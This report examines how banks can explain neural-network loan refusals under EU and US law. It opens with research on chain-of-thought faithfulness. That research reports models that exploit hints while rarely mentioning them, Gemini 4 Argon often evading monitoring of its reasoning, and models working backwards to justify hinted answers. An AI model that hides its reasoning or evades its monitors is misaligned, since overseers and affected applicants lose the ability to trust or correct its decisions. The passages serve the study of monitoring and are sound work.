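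Models can also learn to leave things out when nobody penalises their reasoning. Young describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues rewarded models only for their answers. The models learned to exploit hints to earn more reward, but their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. A bank that never trained its model to write acceptable reasons still cannot assume that the model's reasoning is complete.

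### When written reasoning is informative

Google still relies on its models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company considers this one of its most effective monitoring techniques, and avoids training its models directly against the monitors so that the reasoning stays useful. Monitoring can work even when the reasoning is an incomplete account of the computation, as long as it reveals misbehaviour often enough.

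A model's written reasoning is most likely to be informative when the model cannot do the task without it. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning, but becomes worse at hard tasks when it does. However, Arcuschin and colleagues point out that reasoning can be necessary for a decision and still omit some of what influenced it.

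*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint. In the religion example, the sentence about religion may have led the model to describe the applicant's debts more harshly, and that description may then have led to the refusal. If so, the debts were a real step towards the decision, and the reasoning reported that step correctly. An omission therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning was made up. This would be little help to the applicant, who would still not know why the model described her debts so harshly.

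Researchers can test whether a step in a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing that step. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks. The bank could change "her debts are high" to "her debts are low" and let the model continue from there. If the model still refused her, that sentence probably had little to do with the decision. The bank could also ask for a decision without any written reasoning. A large model can probably weigh twenty facts without writing anything down, so the reasoning may be optional for a loan decision.

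Researchers can sometimes check a model's stated reasoning against its internal activity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step that its reasoning described, the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning sometimes described a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. Their method captures only part of the computation, so a missing trace does not prove that no calculation took place. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate such checks by translating the model's internal activity into words as it writes its reasoning, and training a classifier to detect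 when the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

Reasoning that mentions a suspicious factor is much more useful to the applicant than reasoning that omits it. In its reasoning, the model Grok 4.1 Fast often guessed people's ethnicity from their names and, in loan cases, described such details as irrelevant to the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues' test counts even a denial like this as a mention, so a model can pass while wrongly denying that a factor made a difference. But the denial at least shows that the model inferred the applicant's ethnicity. Her lawyer should therefore ask the bank for the full reasoning as well as the letter and, if the reasoning contains such a remark, have an expert rerun her application under a different name.

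## The duty to give reasons in European law

European law sometimes forbids the use of a system that nobody can explain, but more often it allows the system and requires whoever uses it to give reasons. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final word on what EU law means, ruled that governments may not screen air passengers with certain self-learning systems. Banks face no such ban, but they have to explain why they refuse a loan.

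### Air passengers and self-learning systems

Under an EU directive from 2016, airlines send governments their booking records, which can include a passenger's seat, luggage, payment details and meal requests. To decide whom to examine more closely, national units automatically compare the records with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. The organisation Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and the Belgian Constitutional Court asked the CJEU whether the directive was valid.

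In *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres* (2022), the CJEU upheld the Passenger Name Record Directive but restricted it heavily. It held in paragraph 194 that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change them, "as well as the weighting of those criteria", without human intervention or review. It reasoned more broadly in paragraph 195 that, because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged a passenger. The passenger could then lose the right to an effective remedy in court, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

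Lawyers disagree about how much the court's ruling forbids. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls it a de facto ban on machine-learning algorithms. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, argues that the court prohibited only systems that change their own criteria without any human involvement, or that are too opaque to allow an effective remedy. Thönnes notes that people take part in some kinds of machine learning, and that future systems might produce satisfactory reasons for their results.

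The two readings differ less than they seem to, since Thönnes accepts that the prohibition may cover most of the AI software available in 2022. They could differ over a network like the bank's, which stops changing once its engineers have trained and tested it. If testing counts as human review, such a network might satisfy paragraph 194, even though nobody has reviewed what its individual weights do. But it would fail paragraph 195 if nobody could explain why it flagged a particular passenger. Inference-opacity is therefore a bigger obstacle to using such a network than the fact that it learned its criteria from data.

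The court also required a person to review every match using clear and objective criteria. It said that passengers must be able to decide, with full knowledge of the relevant facts, whether to go to court. Thönnes could not tell from the judgment what the review criteria should be. This is a serious gap, because an officer who knows only that a program flagged someone has nothing to check the result against.

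### Which laws protect a refused borrower

The ruling on air passengers interprets a directive about law enforcement, so the refused applicant cannot use it to stop her bank from using a neural network. But three other EU laws may entitle her to an explanation:

| Law | Refusals covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
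| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Decisions where assessing the borrower involved automated processing of personal data | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 (unclear) |

### When the GDPR applies

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If a bank's software refuses everyone with a score above 0.5, each refusal meets all three conditions, even though people chose the cut-off. An employee who merely passes on the result is unlikely to change this.

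Article 22 prohibits such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 also strictly limits basing the decision on sensitive data, such as her ethnic origin, religion or health.

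The bank must tell her about automated decisions when it collects her data. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for her. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for the same information later, including after a refusal.

### A decisive score is a decision

If a bank buys its credit scores from an agency, the agency could claim that it makes no decisions, while the bank could claim that it does not know how the agency calculated the scores. The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

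A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse sided with the agency, and OQ went to court.

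The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision because lenders relied heavily on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the bank generally would not have the information to give her one.

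The court did not say exactly how decisive a score must be to count as a decision in its own right. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants whose scores are too low, the case closely resembles SCHUFA. The score is much less clearly a decision if loan officers approve 40 of those 100 after looking at their circumstances. An applicant would need the bank's records to tell which is true.

The ruling also means that the agency's scoring is lawful only if one of the three exceptions applies. The German court considered the exception for national law the relevant one, but had serious doubts about the German provision, which regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

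### The right to an explanation

SCHUFA settled who owes the information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided what that information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency, Dun & Bradstreet, to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK more than it already had. It had told her that certain socio-demographic data about her received "equal weighting". In October 2019, the court found this insufficient. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, but the city refused on the ground that the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing further.

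CK challenged the city's refusal before the Administrative Court in Vienna. The court noticed that the score and other details the agency had given CK suggested that her credit was very good, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The agency's explanation was apparently unfaithful. CK might never have discovered this if the agency had made up a low score and a plausible reason for it.

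To enforce the 2019 decision, the Vienna court had to determine exactly what the agency must do. It thought that only an expert could work this out, so it appointed one, who wanted the agency to disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- its mathematical formula
- the value it gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

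To let CK check whether this information was true, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

The CJEU started with the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" and compared it across the GDPR's language versions. Some emphasise that the information must be useful or relevant, and others that it must be important. In English and German, the phrase can also mean that the information must be understandable. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It also considered why people need the information, and concluded that they cannot properly contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it.

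The court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system worked and of its result. This was significant because the word "explanation" appears in the GDPR's preamble but not in Article 15 or Article 22. The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data and be concise and easy to understand.

A company therefore cannot comply by handing over an algorithm or another complex formula, or by describing every step of the process in detail. If the bank sent the applicant all 3,550 weights, or every multiplication that led to 0.794, the information would be accurate but useless to her. If the bank sent a clear letter citing her debts when the network had relied on her district, the letter would not describe the principles "actually applied". The court thus requires an explanation to be faithful and short,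 although shortening it tends to make it less faithful.

According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and how. The court said it could be appropriate for a company to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The word "could" means that such an explanation is neither compulsory nor automatically enough.

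The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) adds that a company may have to give people access to data it has created about them, such as a credit profile. The applicant could therefore ask for her score as well as the facts behind it. Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* emphasises that the explanation should let people check whether their data are accurate. If the bank had recorded the applicant's debts as $18,000 instead of $8,000, she could spot the mistake and have it corrected even if nobody could explain the rest of the network.

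The judgment does not appear to excuse a bank that does not understand its own network. The duty depends on what the bank does to the applicant, whatever kind of model it uses. If the bank cannot find out how its network used her data, it may have to choose a model it can explain.

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and the CJEU's rulings on what a law means normally cover events before the ruling. The duty therefore usually applies even if a lender refused someone before the 2025 judgment.

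### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would compromise a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

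The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. The list of scores the Vienna expert wanted would have contained information about other customers, and so would a list of the past borrowers who most influenced the bank's network. A judge could examine such a list without showing it to the applicant.

This procedure could make it harder for companies to give false explanations. An authority with access to the bank's network could change the applicant's debt figure, rerun the network and check whether the bank's counterfactual was right. The applicant could not do this with the letter alone. The GDPR already allows authorities to demand all the information they need for their work, so a lack of time or expertise may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of legal power.

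Arthur Cox suggests that companies can reduce the risk of having to disclose secrets by preparing simple explanations in advance. This is sensible if the explanations are true. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a simple explanation, but it contradicted the result, which led the Vienna court to ask whether people have a right to check what a company tells them.

### Consumer credit

The refused applicant may have a stronger right under Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, which the EU adopted in 2023 and which has applied since 20 November 2026. The directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Each country implements it through its own legislation, so some details and penalties vary.

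Article 18 applies when a lender's assessment of whether a consumer can repay "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if that processing is not the sole basis for the decision. It would therefore still apply if a loan officer looked at the applicant's score of 0.794, read her file and then refused her. In that case, the bank might argue that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply because a person had made the decision.

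The lender must tell a rejected applicant about the refusal without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her that and inform her of her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the refusal, though the lender does not have to change its decision.

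Courts have had almost no time to interpret these duties. The meaning of a "risk" of automated processing is especially unclear. The applicant's lawyer might argue that this includes the chance that an equally accurate network would have approved her. If a court agreed, the bank would have to measure predictive multiplicity before it could give a full explanation. The bank could reply that the word covers only familiar risks, such as mistakes in her data.

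### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, creates a similar right for many other decisions. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, such as assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Article 86, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces, covers decisions based on the output of these systems, except those used in critical infrastructure. The right applies if the decision has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similar degree, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

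The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than on its developer. A bank that bought its network from a software company could not send the applicant to that company for an explanation. The bank's duty is less clear if a credit agency runs the network and sends the bank only a score, because the bank might argue that it is not the deployer.

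Like the Consumer Credit Directive, Article 86 applies even if the decision is not solely automated. It also requires an explanation of the system's role. The bank would have to say, for example, that the network calculated a risk of 0.794, that the bank refuses everyone above 0.5, and whether anyone could have made an exception. Listing the applicant's debts and missed payments would not explain the system's role.

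Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters less to a refused borrower than to, for example, a rejected job applicant whose file a manager reviewed. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, holds that the GDPR's definition of the right to explanation also applies to the AI Act. If that is right, the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* governs Article 86 too. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC asks the EU for guidelines to ensure that people can act on the explanations they receive.

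The starting date of this right is uncertain. In 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. That regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. But the right is in Article 86, which is part of Chapter IX, and the general starting date under the amended Article 113 is still 2 August 2026.

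On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since August. A deployer could object that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so no system listed in Annex III is legally high-risk until December 2027. But Article 86 itself refers to Annex III, and a company can tell someone how it reached a decision without a technical standard. The literal reading seems slightly better, so a careful deployer would prepare explanations now, though some courts may disagree.

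The postponement does affect a related duty in Article 26, which is in Section 3 of Chapter III. That article requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. If Article 86 already applies, some people can demand an explanation from a deployer even though the AI Act does not yet require the deployer to tell them it used AI.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Reuters reported that it was the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

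The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. It went to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated accounts when low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their Uber income while they were locked out. According to the French authority's statement, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), no human intervened in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the decisions.

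Uber has stopped the practices but appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς* reports that Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, saying that it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021. The number of people affected may influence the size of the fine on appeal, but not whether the decisions were lawful.

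The findings do not depend on whether Uber used a neural network. The GDPR restricts even an easily understood rule, such as one that suspends drivers whose average rating falls below a certain number, if no human is involved and the consequences are serious. A bank would therefore still be subject to Article 22 if it replaced its network with a simple formula, although its refusals would be much easier to explain.

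### Looser rules in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but relaxed those on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. As the law firm Mills & Reeve explains in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), companies there can now justify such decisions by their "legitimate interests", whereas in the EU they must rely on a contract, legal authorisation or consent. A British bank could therefore cite its interest in processing loan applications quickly, without showing that automation was necessary for the contract. It would still have to tell applicants about its automated decisions and let them contest a refusal and obtain a human review. Mills & Reeve warns that Uber's treatment of its drivers would not necessarily have been legal under the British rules either.

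## The duty to give reasons in United States law

In 1976, long before any lender used neural networks, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The duty applies whether a loan officer, a points system or a neural network made the decision. In that respect it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which is limited to solely automated decisions. But it entitles a refused applicant to much less information than EU law does.

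### The adverse action notice

ECOA prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, religion, sex and national origin. Congress intended the adverse action notice partly to support this ban, since lenders are less likely to discriminate if they have to explain themselves. It also wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes and improve their chances next time.

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. The bank has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must either give specific principal reasons or tell her how to obtain them. It cannot simply say that she did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score, so it would not be enough to tell her that 0.794 is above 0.5.

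The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to repayment, such as the age of the applicant's car. The number of reasons is not fixed, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

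However, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

Suppose the bank correctly identifies four principal reasons for refusing the applicant. The explanatory part of its letter could consist entirely of this list:

- amount of debt
- number of missed payments
- length of credit history
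- district of residence

She would not learn her score, the cut-off, how much each factor counted or what she would have to change to get the loan. Regulation B does not require the bank to tell her that a neural network assessed her. She could guess that less debt would help, but not that her district lowers her score only because her credit history is short. Still, the word "district" might lead her lawyer to ask whether the network was using it as a substitute for birthplace.

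The bank must take the reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If it refused her because of the network's score alone, the reasons must be factors that the network scored. If her score fell into a middle range and a loan officer then refused her after reading her file, the reasons must come from both stages.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that uses a credit agency's score to disclose the score and generally up to four key factors that lowered it. According to the commentary, this disclosure does not replace the reasons for the refusal itself, so the lender cannot just pass on the agency's list.

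### Two acceptable ways to choose the reasons

The commentary describes two methods for choosing the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and the other with the average among all applicants.

The two methods can give different reasons even for a simple scorecard. Suppose another lender adds up points for four factors and requires a total of 100:

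| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 23 | 45 |
| Income | 20 | 25 | 29 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 22 | 23 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | 129 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost the most points on debts (20) and length of residence (17). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on missed payments (30) and debts (22). The results differ because most applicants have missed few payments, while those who barely pass have often missed several. A lender that gives two reasons could therefore leave out either her missed payments or her length of residence, depending on which group it compares her with.

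Regulation B accepts both methods, as well as any other that gives substantially similar results to either. Explanations of the same refusal may therefore differ somewhat, even when anyone can read the scorecard. Unlike a scorecard, the bank's network does not assign points to each fact, so the bank must first estimate each fact's contribution with a method such as SHAP.

### Lenders that do not understand their models

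The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence.

According to an endnote, explanations that lenders produce after the fact only approximate the model, and lenders must be able to check that the approximations are accurate. The endnote added that this might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

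A lender needs a reliable way to identify the factors that mattered most to its decision. It does not need a mechanistic explanation, because the circular did not require it to understand every step of a model's computation, and the notice does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. This requirement is easier to meet than the one the EU's highest court set in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had applied.

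Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), said that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist if it does not accurately and specifically give their reasons. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) explains that the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or what the customer bought there.

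On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular. The National Consumer Law Center's list of withdrawn documents does not include the 2023 circular among those on ECOA (NCLC (2025)). The CFPB objected to issuing guidance that adds to companies' burdens, but did not say that any particular document was wrong. It said it would review the documents and might reissue some.

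The withdrawal left ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary unchanged. NCLC argues that the circular's reasoning is as persuasive as before, because guidance never had the force of law and courts decide for themselves what the best reading of the law is. NCLC has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it seems right about the circular's main point. Regulation B requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for lenders that cannot work them out.

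The endnote about checking explanations is easier to challenge. A lender could argue that Regulation B lets it choose its own method and that a widely used approximation is good enough. The applicant could reply that an unchecked approximation may not "accurately describe" the factors. She has the better argument, but without the circular she would have to persuade a court.

### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

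The CFPB has since changed Regulation B, but not its rules on adverse action notices. It published the most important changes on 22 April 2026, and they took effect on 21 July. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) explains that they removed the "effects test". Under this test, a lending practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal, even if the lender did not intend the harm, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (Hosie, Johnson and Yarows, 2026) describes another change, published on 1 May, which concerns the data that lenders collect on small businesses.

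Removing the effects test makes an accurate notice less useful as evidence of discrimination. Suppose the applicant's expert shows that the network uses her district and short credit history as a substitute for birthplace. Under the old rule, she could have challenged the effect on people born abroad. The new commentary covers neutral criteria only if someone designed or applied them as substitutes "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". Nobody at the bank designed this substitution, which the network learned in training. She might have a case if the bank discovered the substitution and kept using the network, but the bank could reply that it knew about the effect without intending it.

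The CFPB has acted on this view by closing every open examination and investigation that relied on unintended effects, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026). But courts may not accept its reading of ECOA, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the new rule. NCLC adds that borrowers can still bring claims about unintended effects under some state laws and, for mortgages and other home loans, under the federal Fair Housing Act.

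### Colorado

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive law on AI. Companies complained that it was too burdensome, and the AI company x.AI challenged it in federal court. On 14 May 2026, before the state had enforced the law, its governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

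The new law covers automated systems that "materially influence" important decisions in areas such as lending, jobs, housing and insurance. The system's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor, but it need not be the only basis for the decision. A bank could not avoid the law by having a loan officer look at the network's score before refusing someone.

After a refusal, the bank has 30 days to give the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also tell her how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and what types of personal data it used and where they came from. The law does not expressly entitle her to the principal reasons. For a loan, she would get those from the federal notice, which need not mention the network. A rejected job applicant gets no federal notice of this kind.

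The bank can put both sets of information in one letter. A federal notice satisfies the Colorado law only if it also contains what that law requires, so the list of four factors alone would not be enough. The bank would also have to tell her that it used a network to score her and that it refuses everyone above the cut-off, and it would have to explain her rights.

One of these is the right to correct inaccurate personal data, such as a wrong figure for the applicant's debts. She could not use this right to change the score of 0.794 itself, because the law excludes predictions and scores.

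She can also ask for a human review, though the bank has to provide one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must:

- have the authority to change the decision
- have training for the task
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- not simply defer to the system
- have enough information to understand the system's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the principal factors behind its output

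The reviewer needs to know the principal factors behind this applicant's score, so somebody must be able to identify them. The law does not require anyone to give the reviewer the system's weights or source code. If the bank bought its network, the developer must supply the information the bank reasonably needs for its notices, or tell the bank that it is withholding some.

Banks may also withhold trade secrets from applicants, as long as they say so. EU law instead lets an authority or court see the secret and decide how much to disclose. Colorado's law has no such procedure, and applicants cannot sue under it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first, if a fix is possible. (The law also sets out how to divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases.)

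When the governor signed the law, it left open what the notices should contain and how human review should work. The attorney general must adopt rules on both by 1 January 2027. The rules could require a much more informative description of a system's role, or they could allow a standard sentence.

The other uncertainty is x.AI's lawsuit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the old law or its replacement for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on x.AI's request for a preliminary injunction. x.AI had until 11 June to make that request. If the order is still in force in January, a bank could ignore the new law for a while without risking a penalty under it.

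### California

California's rules are closer to the European right to an explanation. The state's privacy agency completed them in September 2025, and businesses that already use automated systems for important decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. People can then ask a business what logic its system uses, how the system processed their data to produce its output about them, and how the business used that output. Businesses can withhold trade secrets.

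These rules require more explanation than Colorado's but cover fewer decisions. They apply only when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they do not cover decisions made by a person who knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to reach a different result.

California's new rules would probably not help the refused loan applicant either, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that financial companies handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That generally includes the information in loan applications. As in Colorado, the rules may matter more to people who are turned down for jobs.

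### Guidance on banks' models

Bank supervisors want banks to understand their models for a different reason, to prevent bad models from losing the banks money. Their main guidance was SR 11-7, issued in 2011, until the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance does not require banks to be able to explain each output. It says that using a model effectively depends on clearly understanding its limitations, and that complexity makes a model riskier. A bank might check whether a model's design is sound by examining the theory behind it. Where this is impractical, the guidance suggests alternatives "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models".

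A bank could therefore follow the guidance by comparing its network with other models instead of explaining the network. Comparing only their overall accuracy would not show why the network refused a particular applicant, but comparing their decisions on individual applicants might show that many equally accurate models would have approved her.

Under the guidance, banks that buy models should understand their design, data and performance, even if the seller keeps some details secret. This could help a bank get the information it needs for its adverse action notices. But the guidance gives applicants no rights, and it is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

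A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, including the bank's small network. If the bank replaced that network with a language model that read applications and wrote its own reasons, the guidance would not cover the new system, even though its explanations would be harder to check. The bank would have to rely on its general risk management to decide what controls the system needed.

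The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these newer systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Meanwhile, Regulation B applies to language models as it does to any other way of deciding on credit. If the model's letter cited only the applicant's debts when her district had been a principal reason, the bank would have broken the rule, however convincing the letter was.

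## Whether the available explanations meet the legal duties

European and United States law impose four main kinds of duty towards a refused applicant, though not all of them apply everywhere. The bank may have to name the factors that counted against her, describe the procedure it applied to her data, give her what she needs to challenge the refusal, and have a person review it. No single kind of explanation is enough for all four:

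| Explanation | Name the factors | Describe the procedure | Enable a challenge | Help a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | No | Only how the bank trained the network | Only if a replay exposes false records | No |
| Data attribution | No | No | If retraining without suspect data changes the result | Rarely |
| Feature scores | Yes, once the bank has checked them | Which facts counted, but not how they combined | Can expose an unlawful factor, but rarely proves an error | Suggest where to look |
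| Counterfactual | Only those whose change would alter the result | In part | Can help to expose wrong data | Shows how close the case was |
| Mechanistic | Yes | Yes, as far as experts have worked it out | Can expose a hidden substitute for birthplace | Yes, with an expert's help |
| Language model's own account | Not reliably | Not reliably | If it mentions something suspicious | May mislead |

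Mechanistic explanations meet the legal duties best, but they take too much work to produce for routine refusals. Most applicants will instead get feature scores or counterfactuals that someone has turned into a letter.

### From feature scores to stated reasons

A lender can use SHAP values to write an adverse action notice. It calculates a value for each fact about the applicant, sets aside those that helped her, ranks the rest, and matches the top few to phrases such as "amount of debt". It must also choose a group to compare her with, and SHAP can use either of the groups that Regulation B accepts.

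The ranking can place an important factor low on the list. In the earlier example, three neurons each added 0.9 to the applicant's total: one for high debts relative to income, one for missed payments, and one for certain districts combined with a short credit history. Suppose the bank compares her with one approved borrower who has the same income but activates none of these neurons. SHAP gives 0.9 each to her debts and missed payments, but splits the third neuron's 0.9 equally between her district and her credit history. If the bank lists the top two reasons, it will leave out her district, although the neuron that uses it contributed as much as each of the other two.

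The bank could test its draft letter by replacing the stated facts with the approved borrower's and running the network again. Changing the applicant's debts and missed payments would lower her total to −0.45, which is enough for approval, so the letter would pass the test. But five of the six pairs of changes would also get her approved, including lower debts and a different district, and the bank would have to try the other pairs to discover this. Since Regulation B requires the bank to give every principal reason, listing all four facts would be safer.

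Neither Selbæk and Hammer nor Bilodeau and colleagues tested the reasons that lenders send to applicants. Translating numbers into phrases can introduce further mistakes.

### Why a strange explanation does not prove a mistake

An applicant needs more than the names of the factors to have a case against the bank. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should lead a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a refusal. Ideally the applicant would show that she would have repaid the loan, but nobody can observe this when the bank decides. She could instead show that she meets the bank's cut-off when the facts about her are correctly recorded and assessed.

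People often distrust explanations because they conflict with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more helped. The refusal may have been right and the hypothetical approval wrong, even though it seems absurd that an applicant should have to borrow 38 marks more to be creditworthy.

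Suppose, for example, that a bank approves anyone with an estimated chance of repayment above 50%, but its model gives people below that level an estimate twice their true chance. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40%, and the bank refuses her. A similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets 52%, and the bank approves him. The first applicant can show that the model treats two similar people differently, but the bank's mistake was approving the second.

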